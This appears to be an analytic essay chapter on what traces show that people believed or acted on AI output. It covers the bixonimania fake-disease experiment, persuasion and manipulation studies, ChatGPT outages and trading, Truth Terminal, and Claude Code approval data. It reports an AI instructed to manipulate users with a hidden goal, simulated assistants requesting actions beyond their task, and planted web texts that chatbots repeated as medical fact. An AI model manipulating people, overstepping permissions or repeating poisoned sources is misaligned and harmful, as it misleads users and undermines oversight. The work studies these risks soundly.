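In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease to see whether chatbots would repeat false information. They called it bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

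The team made the deception easy to spot. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), the second preprint, has fictional authors and describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". It reports stronger effects in people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, although the real Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. It lists funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

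Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini blamed it on too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine, citing an April 2026 report in *Nature*. ThePrint dates these answers to mid-April, and the first preprint appeared only in late April, so the chatbots had probably picked up the condition from the blog posts. They probably found the posts by searching the web, because developers rarely train and release a new model within weeks.

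Some of the chatbots' answers came in response to questions that already named the condition, which makes them a case of reverse flow, but others did not. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls describing pink eyelids and getting suggestions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled these out, mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses, and eventually got bixonimania. She had steered the chatbot a long way, but if she never typed the invented name, it can only have come from the planted texts, whereas an ordinary diagnosis could have come from other sources.

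Human authors cited the fake research. In November 2024 the medical journal *Cureus* published a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). It calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, says further research on the mechanism is under way, and cites the second preprint as its source. *Cureus* retracted the study in March 2026. In its retraction notice, the journal objected to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, according to Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

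Many people took the citation as a sign that the authors had relied on AI. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, wrote that it suggested some researchers use AI to find references and never read the papers. That may be what happened, but the citation can't prove it, because anyone searching the web for blue light and dark circles could have found the preprint directly. Either a chatbot or a hurried author could have written everything Banchhor and colleagues said about bixonimania from the preprint's abstract alone, which calls for further research on the mechanisms and doesn't mention that the participants were made up.

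An older fake condition reached a journal, probably without a chatbot's involvement. Retraction Watch (2025) reported on a case study in the journal *Medicine* about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics believed the case study's images came from a 2015 satirical paper that described a condition of the same name. *Medicine* retracted the case study in August 2025, along with five other papers that shared some of its authors.

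To distinguish between these routes, a verifier would need a detail that the chatbot added. ThePrint reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave the prevalence of bixonimania as one in 90,000 people. The second preprint gives no such figure. If none of the other planted texts did either, and a paper repeated the figure before journalists reported it, that would be good evidence that the paper's authors had used Perplexity. Banchhor and colleagues' study doesn't contain the figure.

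### Whether researchers should plant falsehoods

The main argument for the experiment is that it revealed a weakness anybody could exploit, and did fairly little harm. Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted physicians and patients to limit the harm, and the supposed symptoms were mild. She also warns that others could use the same method maliciously.

However, people who asked chatbots about sore eyes had not agreed to take part in the experiment, and some may have received a false diagnosis. The retraction also removed a study of 250 real patients from the medical literature. Its authors were responsible for checking their sources, but they could not have made this mistake without the experiment. Osmanovic Thunström cannot say how far the falsehood spread. She told Scientific American that other papers had probably cited the preprint and that she hoped reviewers had stopped them.

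The hardest problem is deciding when to correct the record. *Scientific Hoaxes and the Predatory Paradox*, a book chapter, describes a deliberately misleading study of chocolate that John Bohannon and colleagues published in 2015. The journal retracted it shortly afterwards so that other researchers would not rely on its data. A tracer, however, works only until someone announces that it is false. Once *Nature* had reported the experiment, people had new reasons to write about bixonimania, and the word no longer identified its source. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, after it had been available for 23 months to anyone searching for help with their eyes.

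That was too long to leave a false medical claim in public, especially since the chatbots had repeated it within weeks. The team could have withdrawn the preprints that spring and still shown what it set out to show, though it would not have learned that researchers would cite them.

A developer could get some of the benefits of a tracer without having the chatbot say anything false. The chatbot could choose at random between two equally accurate examples, such as Stockholm and Milan for a city that charges drivers to enter the centre, just as chance decided which of two ordinary words it used in the experiment with cups and mugs. One match would be weak evidence. But if the answer contained nine such choices, a person who had never seen it and was equally likely to pick either option each time would match all nine about once in 512 times. Few people repeat nine details from one answer, so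 the method would work better for long documents than for speeches.

### What the author believed

Suppose a verifier has established that the 2021 study cited in the transport official's briefing doesn't exist, that a chatbot invented it, and that nobody had cited it before. This is strong evidence that somebody used a model to prepare the briefing and that nobody looked up the reference. The official may have trusted the chatbot so much that checking seemed unnecessary, or she may just as easily have needed a footnote quickly and not cared what it said.

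The reference also doesn't show where she got the opinion it supports. She may have already held that view and asked the chatbot only for a study to back it. Counting references can't distinguish such requests from open questions whose answers changed someone's mind.

She can't have been persuaded by reading the study, because it doesn't exist. At most she believed what the chatbot told her about it. If an aide added the reference and she never looked at the footnotes, she has no belief about the study and has only accepted the reference by putting her name to the briefing.

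Banchhor and colleagues went further by stating in their own text that bixonimania was an emerging condition. They had a good opportunity to act on that statement, because they had recorded each patient's screen time and found that patients with darker circles spent longer looking at screens. But they sorted the 250 patients into four established categories, none of which was bixonimania.

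## Money donated, invested or traded

Banchhor and colleagues risked no money by calling bixonimania an emerging condition. Someone who puts money behind a claim gives a verifier more evidence. Suppose a city resident gets the same forecast as the transport official, that the congestion charge will fail, and the next morning buys £500 of shares in a company that runs car parks in the centre. She stands to lose money if the forecast is wrong. Her broker and bank also keep dated records of the purchase that she can't easily change.

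A bet can even put a number on a belief. If a contract pays £1 should the charge fail, and she buys it for 60p, her expected gain is:

expected gain = p × £1 − £0.60

Here p is the probability she gives to failure, so she expects a profit only if p is above 60%. This assumes she bought the contract for profit and will keep it to the end. She may have bought it for fun, or because she places a bet every Friday. If she also owns shares in the firm that makes the charge's cameras, she might pay 60p as insurance even if she thinks failure is unlikely. Or she may plan to sell the contract at 70p, which only requires her to guess what other people will believe, not to have an opinion about the charge.

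### A chatbot against professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether a chatbot could raise more money than professional canvassers. In the last of their four experiments, 2,888 online participants had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The partner was Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers, or an AI that talked about a neutral subject. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a human.

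The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

People who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more on average than the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more (1.5 to 11.6). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which matches the two averages, but the canvassers' effect is so uncertain that the true ratio could be quite different. The 14.7p difference between the two effects is more certain (11.3 to 18.1). Claude increased the share of people who gave something by 6.0 percentage points, and those donors also gave about 13p more.

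Random assignment makes this good evidence that the conversations influenced what people did. It is much less clear whether they changed beliefs, because somebody who already thought well of Save the Children could have given more without coming to believe anything new. Participants rated their support for the charity and their willingness to donate before the conversation, but the main text reports no second rating afterwards. Participants also rated their conversation partner on 14 statements about ways of encouraging people to give, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. The largest gap was 15.0 points, for helping people plan how they would act, and the gap for facts about what donations achieve was 10.3 points.

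In a separate experiment with canvassers from the same firm, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models moved opinions on UK policies 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. The AI therefore outperformed canvassers on both attitudes and donations, but the two experiments used different people, topics and instructions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes and actions in the same experiments, and found that the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Behaviour changed mainly among people who already supported the cause. If charity works the same way, much of the extra money came from people who already agreed with Claude.

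The stakes were also low, because participants were deciding what to do with a pound the researchers had given them a few minutes earlier, not their own money. About four and a half months later, they received another £1 and the same choice, and neither the conversations with Claude nor those with the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

### Trading when the chatbot is offline

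Researchers can hardly randomly assign which professional traders can use a chatbot. But occasional unexpected ChatGPT outages provide a natural experiment, because users lose access for reasons unrelated to what they believe about any company.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, used such failures to study the US stock market. They found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, according to *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article by Chong from their university. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, and the researchers checked the news to make sure no other services had failed at the same times.

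Trading volume fell during the outages, but accounts of the study differ on how much. Chong gives roughly 10% of the average level, while another article from the university, SMU in Singapore, gives roughly 6% for the same eight outages. Either figure is surprisingly large for a product less than a year old. For comparison, Chong says turnover fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. Because there were only eight outages, I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

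The details of the decline make that direction more believable. Trading began to fall about 30 minutes after an outage started, as we would expect if people used ChatGPT to digest information before trading rather than to place orders. Cheng and colleagues also found a larger decline for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. A rush of users on a busy news day can't easily explain the decline, even though it could cause an outage, because such a rush would normally come with more trading.

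Still, a fall in trading volume during a ChatGPT outage shows only that traders relied on the tool, not that they believed any particular thing it had told them. Trades count towards volume equally whether users were following ChatGPT's advice or betting against it. An analyst might have used it to summarise a company report or fix a spreadsheet, and traded less because the work took longer without it. Some traders may have waited for it to come back. An outage also withholds every output at once, so the comparison estimates the effect of access to ChatGPT over those hours and can't isolate the effect of one forecast about one company.

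*Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors (people who trade with their own money). Nearly half used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information.

The direction of trades is more useful to a verifier than their number. Retail investors' trades began to match a measure of AI sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the match fell away during outages, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025). If the trades and the AI sentiment had matched only because both reflected the same news, the match should have lasted through the outages, when the news was still available. The change during outages is therefore evidence that the content of ChatGPT's answers affected what people bought and sold, and it is stronger evidence than a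 fall in trading volume.

The same study also shows that a match between trades and AI sentiment is weak evidence of influence without an outage for comparison. The trades of short sellers, who bet that prices will fall, already matched AI sentiment before ChatGPT existed. The researchers infer that short sellers had their own machine learning tools, perhaps as early as 2010. That may be so, but the trades and the AI sentiment could also have both reflected the same news.

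A professor quoted by CUHK Business School argues that generative AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment" and has no independent influence on trading. He adds that users who trust its answers may act on them and push a price up. If the first claim means that chatbots make no difference to trading, it is hard to reconcile with the outage results, because an outage should then change nothing. The results fit the second claim well, because a chatbot that passes on other people's opinions can still bring them to investors who would not otherwise have seen them.

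*Generative AI and Asset Management* also uses outages, to test whether reliance on AI raises hedge funds' returns. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, uses 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 to study whether ChatGPT leads retail investors to crowd into the same trades. Herding is the more useful outcome for a verifier, because people who act on the same answer should trade in the same direction.

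### A national ban

A national ban lasts longer than an outage, and people in other countries provide a comparison group. After Italy unexpectedly banned ChatGPT in 2023, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts relative to the foreign analysts. Bad news about a company can't easily explain the difference, since both groups were following that company.

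The researchers also ran software that detects AI-generated text, and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. This check matters because the ban could change exposure only if at least some people complied. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues also report in a working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, especially for companies with few analysts or institutional investors. A wider gap often means that traders are less sure what a share is worth. Like the fall in trading volume, these results show reliance on a tool, not belief in its output.

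Outages and bans also miss influence that has already happened. *AIDA* (2026), a study built on a registry of AI outages, found that cryptocurrency trading bots kept trading at close to their normal rates while AI providers were down. For bots that profit from price differences between markets, the comparison with nearby days rules out a decline of more than about a tenth. But a model may have helped someone write such a bot months earlier, and an outage does not undo that. Similarly, a resident who read the forecast about the congestion charge on Monday will still believe it if the chatbot fails on Tuesday.

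### Statements that come true because people believe them

A prediction can also come true because people give money in response to it. Suppose a chatbot tells residents that a legal challenge to the congestion charge will reach its £50,000 fundraising target. People who had thought their £20 would be wasted now expect others to give, so they give too, and the challenge reaches its target.

Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he defined it as a false belief about a situation that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. He illustrated it with an invented bank run, in which depositors fear that a sound bank will fail, rush to withdraw their money and so make it fail. He applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination.

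A bank run also shows how a payment can mislead a verifier. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound should still withdraw her money if she expects the others to panic. Her withdrawal shows that she expects a run, but she may think the rumour that started it is false.

Some people who experiment with language models call such ideas hyperstitions. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, trace the word to a group of philosophers and artists at Warwick University in the 1990s. They quote Nick Land, one of the group's founders, who contrasts superstitions, which are merely false, with hyperstitions, which "function causally to bring about their own reality". Land thought capitalism was especially sensitive to hyperstitions because it depends partly on confidence.

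People make such statements without a model's help. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that technologists' promises about AI that could match people at every intellectual task attract investment, which then helps create the technology. The argument is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much investors would have invested without the promises.

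A prediction that comes true may just have been a good forecast. If the legal challenge had already raised £45,000 when the chatbot answered, the answer could have been right without influencing anyone. To show that a statement made itself true, a verifier has to establish that it came before the money, that the people who paid had encountered it, and that the money would not have come without it.

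### Truth Terminal

One well-known candidate is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own X account. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released it in the spring of 2024, and at first it had a few dozen followers, according to the journalist Burt Helm. Ayrey had trained it partly on material from conversations between copies of Claude, which included jokes about a pornographic internet meme called "goatse".

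On 9 July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 of bitcoin to a wallet address the account had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey confirmed the transfer.

Truth Terminal posted about a new species called "Goatseus Maximus" and wrote that it would continue "until I manifest it into existence". An anonymous user, inspired by the posts, then created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, and Truth Terminal soon endorsed it, as Shanahan and Singler describe. Protos rejects the story that went viral that October, in which an AI funded by Andreessen had created the coin itself and advertised it to traders until it was worth more than $225 million.

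The plan to launch a token seems to have come before the grant. International Business Times had listed a token launch among the projects that the grant would help to fund, and Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, published the next day, also mentioned a planned coin. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, from Andreessen's own firm, agree that an anonymous developer created GOAT, but their claim that the grant sparked the chatbot's ambition to launch a token is therefore doubtful.

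A coin's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins, not the total that buyers have paid. If a billion coins exist and one sells for 50 cents, the market value is $500 million, even if buyers have spent only a few million dollars altogether. GOAT's market value passed $500 million in little more than a week, but the $50,000 is the only figure in the story that measures a payment.

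The grant and the purchases of GOAT need separate tests.

| What a verifier must show | Andreessen's grant | Purchases of GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| The statement came first | Plans and a wallet address came first, but the reports mention no prediction that the money would come | The name came first, but the quoted posts predicted neither a coin nor its price |
| The payers had encountered it | Yes, he talked with the account in public | Likely for the coin's creator, unknown for most buyers |
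| The money would not otherwise have come | Probably, since he would have had no such account to fund | Unknown, since Andreessen's fame and the rising price also attracted buyers |

The grant is a clear case of a chatbot's output leading to a payment, but a poor example of a belief making itself true. According to Helm, Andreessen joked with the account and flattered it before he paid, apparently to help fund Ayrey's project. He could have paid because he found it funny or thought the experiment was worth $50,000, without believing anything it posted. A verifier would also need to know how much Ayrey controlled the account, which Know Your Meme called "supposedly autonomous".

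Shanahan and Singler call the episode "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition". That is a fair description of how the coin came to exist, because its name is as distinctive as an invented reference and probably nobody would have chosen it without Truth Terminal's posts. The coin's price is weaker evidence of the chatbot's influence. Andreessen's posts had already drawn attention to Truth Terminal, so some buyers may have been following him rather than the chatbot. Others could have thought the prophecy was nonsense and bought the coin because they expected somebody else to pay more for it.

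A cryptocurrency's public ledger records when each wallet bought the coin, but not what its owner had read. An experimenter could learn more by having an AI-run account endorse one of two similar new coins, chosen at random, and comparing the purchases that followed. The difference would estimate the endorsement's influence on buying, but not on belief. The people who bought last would probably lose their money.

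## Permissions granted to AI systems

People can also rely on an AI by letting it act for them. An AI agent is a model with tools for tasks such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. Suppose the transport official has an agent that manages her office's data. It requests permission to delete a folder of old traffic counts, on the grounds that a newer file contains the same figures. She clicks "allow", and the system logs the request, her answer and the time. If this claim is wrong, she loses the counts, so her approval looks like good evidence that she believed it.

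She might have clicked the same button without reading the reason, or because she already knew the folder was redundant. She may also have been unable to tell what she was approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code, and a user who approves it without seeing that code can't have formed a belief about what it says.

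### One action, a standing rule or a whole company

Users can approve an agent's actions one at a time, or they can give standing approval for future actions by clicking "don't ask again", writing a rule that allows certain commands, or turning the prompts off. A standing approval may reflect a general expectation that the agent will behave, but a verifier can't easily connect it to any particular statement the agent made.

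An organisation can also widen access for everybody at once, as Garner Health did when it made automatic approval the default for all 550 employees, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such a decision may be evidence of what the managers believed about the agent, but not of what the employees believed.

### Usage data from Claude Code

Anthropic collected the most detailed public figures, which are for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before every file change and every command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

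People give AI agents more control as they gain experience with them, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

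The company interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of accumulating trust, but notes that some users may just have been changing a default they disliked. The rise could also be a selection effect: people who distrusted the agent may have quit before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their mind.

Anthropic published further figures in August 2026.

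| Permission in Claude Code | How often users grant it |
|---|---|
| One action | They approve 97% of prompts |
| A plan for a task | They reject 39% of plans |
| A written rule letting some commands run without asking | 49.5% of active command-line users had created one by June 2026 |
| "Don't ask again" for commands, or a mode that bypasses prompts | 62% of users had used at least one of these |
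| A session that bypasses prompts from the start | 25% of interactive sessions |

Anthropic was arguing for a new default, called auto mode, in which a model reviews each action instead of the user. It therefore had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check them against the logs.

Other people may be much less willing to grant standing approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people from outside the software industry each set rules for four kinds of action by a simulated assistant, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. But when the assistant then asked to do things beyond its task, they approved 67% of the requests.

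### Why a high approval rate says little

In a hypothetical case, people approve 97% of the requests that a task warrants and 94% of those it does not. An approval is then about 1.03 times as likely for a warranted request as for an unwarranted one (97/94), so it is little evidence that the person judged the request rather than approving it out of habit. A refusal is more informative because it is twice as likely for an unwarranted request (6% against 3%).

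The overall approval rate is even less informative. If 30 of 1,000 requests are unwarranted, a careful reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the unwarranted ones.

To tell these two reviewers apart, researchers need to know which requests people should have refused, so they can plant some that are clearly unsafe. In a study for Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. But the testers were working in a test environment, and people whose own files were at risk might have read more carefully.

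Yan got a much better result from 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action individually. The assistant's scripted day had 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the unrequested ones, so they were about 2.3 times as likely to approve a required action and about ten times as likely to refuse an unrequested one. Approval also varied among the unrequested actions, as 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The experiment had few prompts and described each action in plain language, which probably helped.

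If an official approves an AI agent's good requests and refuses its bad ones, that doesn't show that the agent influenced her. She may be judging the requests by what she already knows about her files and ignoring the agent's reasons.

### Other reasons to approve

Fatigue is the best-documented alternative explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

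Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing and test the result afterwards. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Their interviews support this better than the usage data support Anthropic's reading, because a count of approvals doesn't show why people approved.

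The permissions that users grant also depend on default settings. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen otherwise. Before then, users who left the settings alone had to approve each action, but now most actions go ahead without their approval. An increase in automatic approval after that date would therefore be poor evidence that users had come to trust the agent. Automatic approval can also increase because an employer chose the setting or told staff to use it.

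People also approve more readily when they can undo the action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and one interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes. If the official has a backup of the traffic counts, she can accept the agent's reason for deleting the folder, and let it do so, without believing that reason.

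Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. If permissions closely followed people's beliefs about agents, we would expect those who knew about the dangers to be more careful, not less. Perhaps developers who approve freely see more go wrong. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but the results give little support to the idea that people who approve actions freely think agents are safe.

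Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving their agents' actions, either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Weight of advice

Approval logs usually lack the person's opinion before the agent gave its reason. Research on advice supplies this by asking for an initial estimate, showing the advice and then asking for a final estimate. Those three numbers give a measure called weight of advice:

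weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the official first estimates that the congestion charge will send 100 extra cars a day down a street. The AI advises 200, and she settles on 150. The weight is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5, which means she moved halfway to the advice. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's.

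The measure is undefined when the advice equals a person's initial estimate, because the denominator is zero, although the advice may have made her much surer. It is also unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If she starts at 100, hears 102 and ends at 104, the weight is 2. Researchers can reduce these problems by also recording confidence.

They also need to separate using advice from seeking it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game in which participants saw advice automatically after their initial forecast in some rounds. In others, they had to type a code within a time limit to see advice from a "personal AI". The automatic rounds measure how much people rely on advice once they have it, because everyone saw the advice, not only those who chose to seek it.

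### An assistant that is always wrong

The initial answer was especially useful in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered those again. For the first four discussions, the researchers set some AI assistants to argue only for correct answers and others only for wrong ones. The fifth discussion measured how much participants still relied on the assistant.

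When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, they trusted the helpful assistants 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive, so the gap isn't evidence that being wrong made an assistant more persuasive. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

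The questions were deliberately hard. In an earlier check, students got 47% of them right, which is no better than guessing. An official who knows her own city's roads should be harder to mislead. But she may go months without learning whether the agent's advice was right, which makes her similar to the participants who got no feedback.

An approval log stores only the equivalent of the final answer, so it can't distinguish people the assistant persuaded from people who already agreed. The initial answer isn't the same as the answer a participant would have given later without the assistant, but the two answers were only a few minutes apart, so there was little time for anything else to change a participant's mind.

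Such experiments can also help distinguish two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says without checking it. A person may approve an output without thinking, or may become convinced because the system's answer sounds confident, and only the second is uptake. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered the proportion of correct answers by about 18 percentage points, made people less willing to suspend judgment and raised their confidence. The increased confidence suggests that many of them had come to believe the advice rather than just clicking through.

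A developer could collect initial answers in real use. Before showing the agent's reason for deleting the folder, the system could ask the official whether she thinks the folder is safe to delete and how sure she is. Asking every time would worsen the fatigue, so the system would have to ask for only a small random sample of requests.

### More telling records

When there is no initial answer, a verifier can look for signs that the person considered the request, such as refusals. Claude Code users reject plans 13 times as often as individual actions, so approval of a plan is probably better evidence that the user read the request than approval of an action. But the reason for a refusal can be unclear. Salerno and colleagues point out that a user may object to one action or to the whole approach, and one of their interviewees refused several requests, but the agent carried on in another way.

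Edits are more specific, but not every system allows them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some systems that offer only "allow" and "deny" and others that let users comment on a plan or change it. If the official changes "delete the folder" to "move it to the archive", she has read the request and probably doubts that the newer file contains everything. Interruptions are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's sample, where Claude assigned the reasons, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

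A question that the user asks the AI before approving its request may be the best evidence of influence that ordinary use produces. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed asks the agent, "why do you want to delete this?" If the official asks this too, receives an explanation and then approves, the log contains a sign of doubt before the explanation and a decision after it. She may still have opened the folder and checked for herself before approving.

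The time users take to decide can reveal differences that an approval rate doesn't show. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports an experiment in which people agreed with algorithmic and human advice equally often but took longer to accept the algorithm's. According to the researchers' model of the decisions, participants required more evidence before accepting or rejecting algorithmic advice than human advice. In a real log, a long delay may only mean that the user was away. A very short delay is more useful, because a user who approves a long script within half a second can't have read it.

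The date a user withdraws a permission can show when they stopped trusting the AI system. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, reliance fell only after evidence of mistakes, so a user who deletes a standing rule may well have just seen the agent fail, although a new company policy could also explain the deletion. To find withdrawn permissions, the verifier needs the history of the settings as well as the current file. The current file can also list permissions that aren't in force. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, ignores rules broad enough to allow any code to run but leaves them in the file.

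Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and only 41 reported logging or auditing what their agents did. A verifier may therefore have to get the records from the company that makes the agent.

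## Checking traces against measured beliefs and combining them

Approval logs, payments and repeated claims rarely come with a measurement of what the person believed. Researchers can calibrate these traces in an experiment by recording belief and behaviour in the same people, then counting how often a trace appears in those who came to believe the AI's output and in those who did not. This is similar to trying out a medical test on patients whose diagnosis doctors already know.

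### How calibration works

Suppose 1,000 people read a chatbot's forecast that a congestion charge will fail, and rate their confidence that it will fail before and after reading. A week later, they can all sign a petition against the charge. Of the 300 whose confidence rose, 120 sign (40%). Of the other 700, 140 sign (20%). Dividing one rate by the other gives the signature's likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(signature | confidence rose) / P(signature | it did not) = 0.40 / 0.20 = 2

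A signature is therefore twice as likely from someone whose confidence rose as from someone whose confidence did not. The ratio for a missing signature is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, so not signing is only slight evidence against uptake.

Some of the 300 would have become more confident anyway, so the researchers also need a randomly chosen group that doesn't read the forecast. If 200 of 1,000 people in that group become more confident, at least 100 of the 300 readers must have become more confident because of the forecast.

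Participants are chosen at random to read the forecast, but whether they believe it depends on the person. The 300 may be people who agree to most things, including petitions. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the new belief caused the signature, though it is still useful evidence if the people a verifier investigates resemble the participants.

### Belief and behaviour in 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, came close to this design. The researchers ran nine experiments in the United Kingdom, the United States and India with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Participants rated a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then talked to an AI that had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions to use manipulative tactics,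 such as appeals to fear. Another third talked to an AI with the same goal but no such instructions. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

After a second rating, participants could act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a further bonus on the investment they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask for advice and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

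The table compares the cards with the AI that was instructed to manipulate. Its percentages are calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios. "Switched sides" covers participants who began on the other side, and "became much surer" covers the rest.

| Outcome | Policy: AI / cards | Finance: AI / cards | Health: AI / cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 49% / 31% | 65% / 35% | 55% / 46% |
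| Became much surer | 56% / 47% | 49% / 17% | 59% / 58% |
| Signed, or asked for advice | 40% / 34% | 20% / 17% | 21% / 20% |
| Gave up or staked money | 15% / 12% | 62% / 52% | 11% / 10% |

The effects on belief and behaviour differed most clearly in finance. The AI increased the share of people who switched funds by 30 percentage points, but requests for advice rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. In health, it persuaded more people to switch supplements but had no detectable effect on either action. Indian participants were more likely to act than those elsewhere in the health and policy experiments, although fewer of them became much surer of their view.

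Akbulut and colleagues reported belief changes and actions in separate tables, so readers can't calculate how often the same person both changed their belief and acted. They plan to release their data, which would allow this. For now, readers can only calculate a likelihood ratio for exposure. A signature was 1.2 times as common after the manipulative AI as after the cards, and the ratios for donating and for staking the bonus were also about 1.2. An action is therefore weak evidence that the person talked to the AI. The ratios might be higher against a group that saw no arguments, because the cards were persuasive too.

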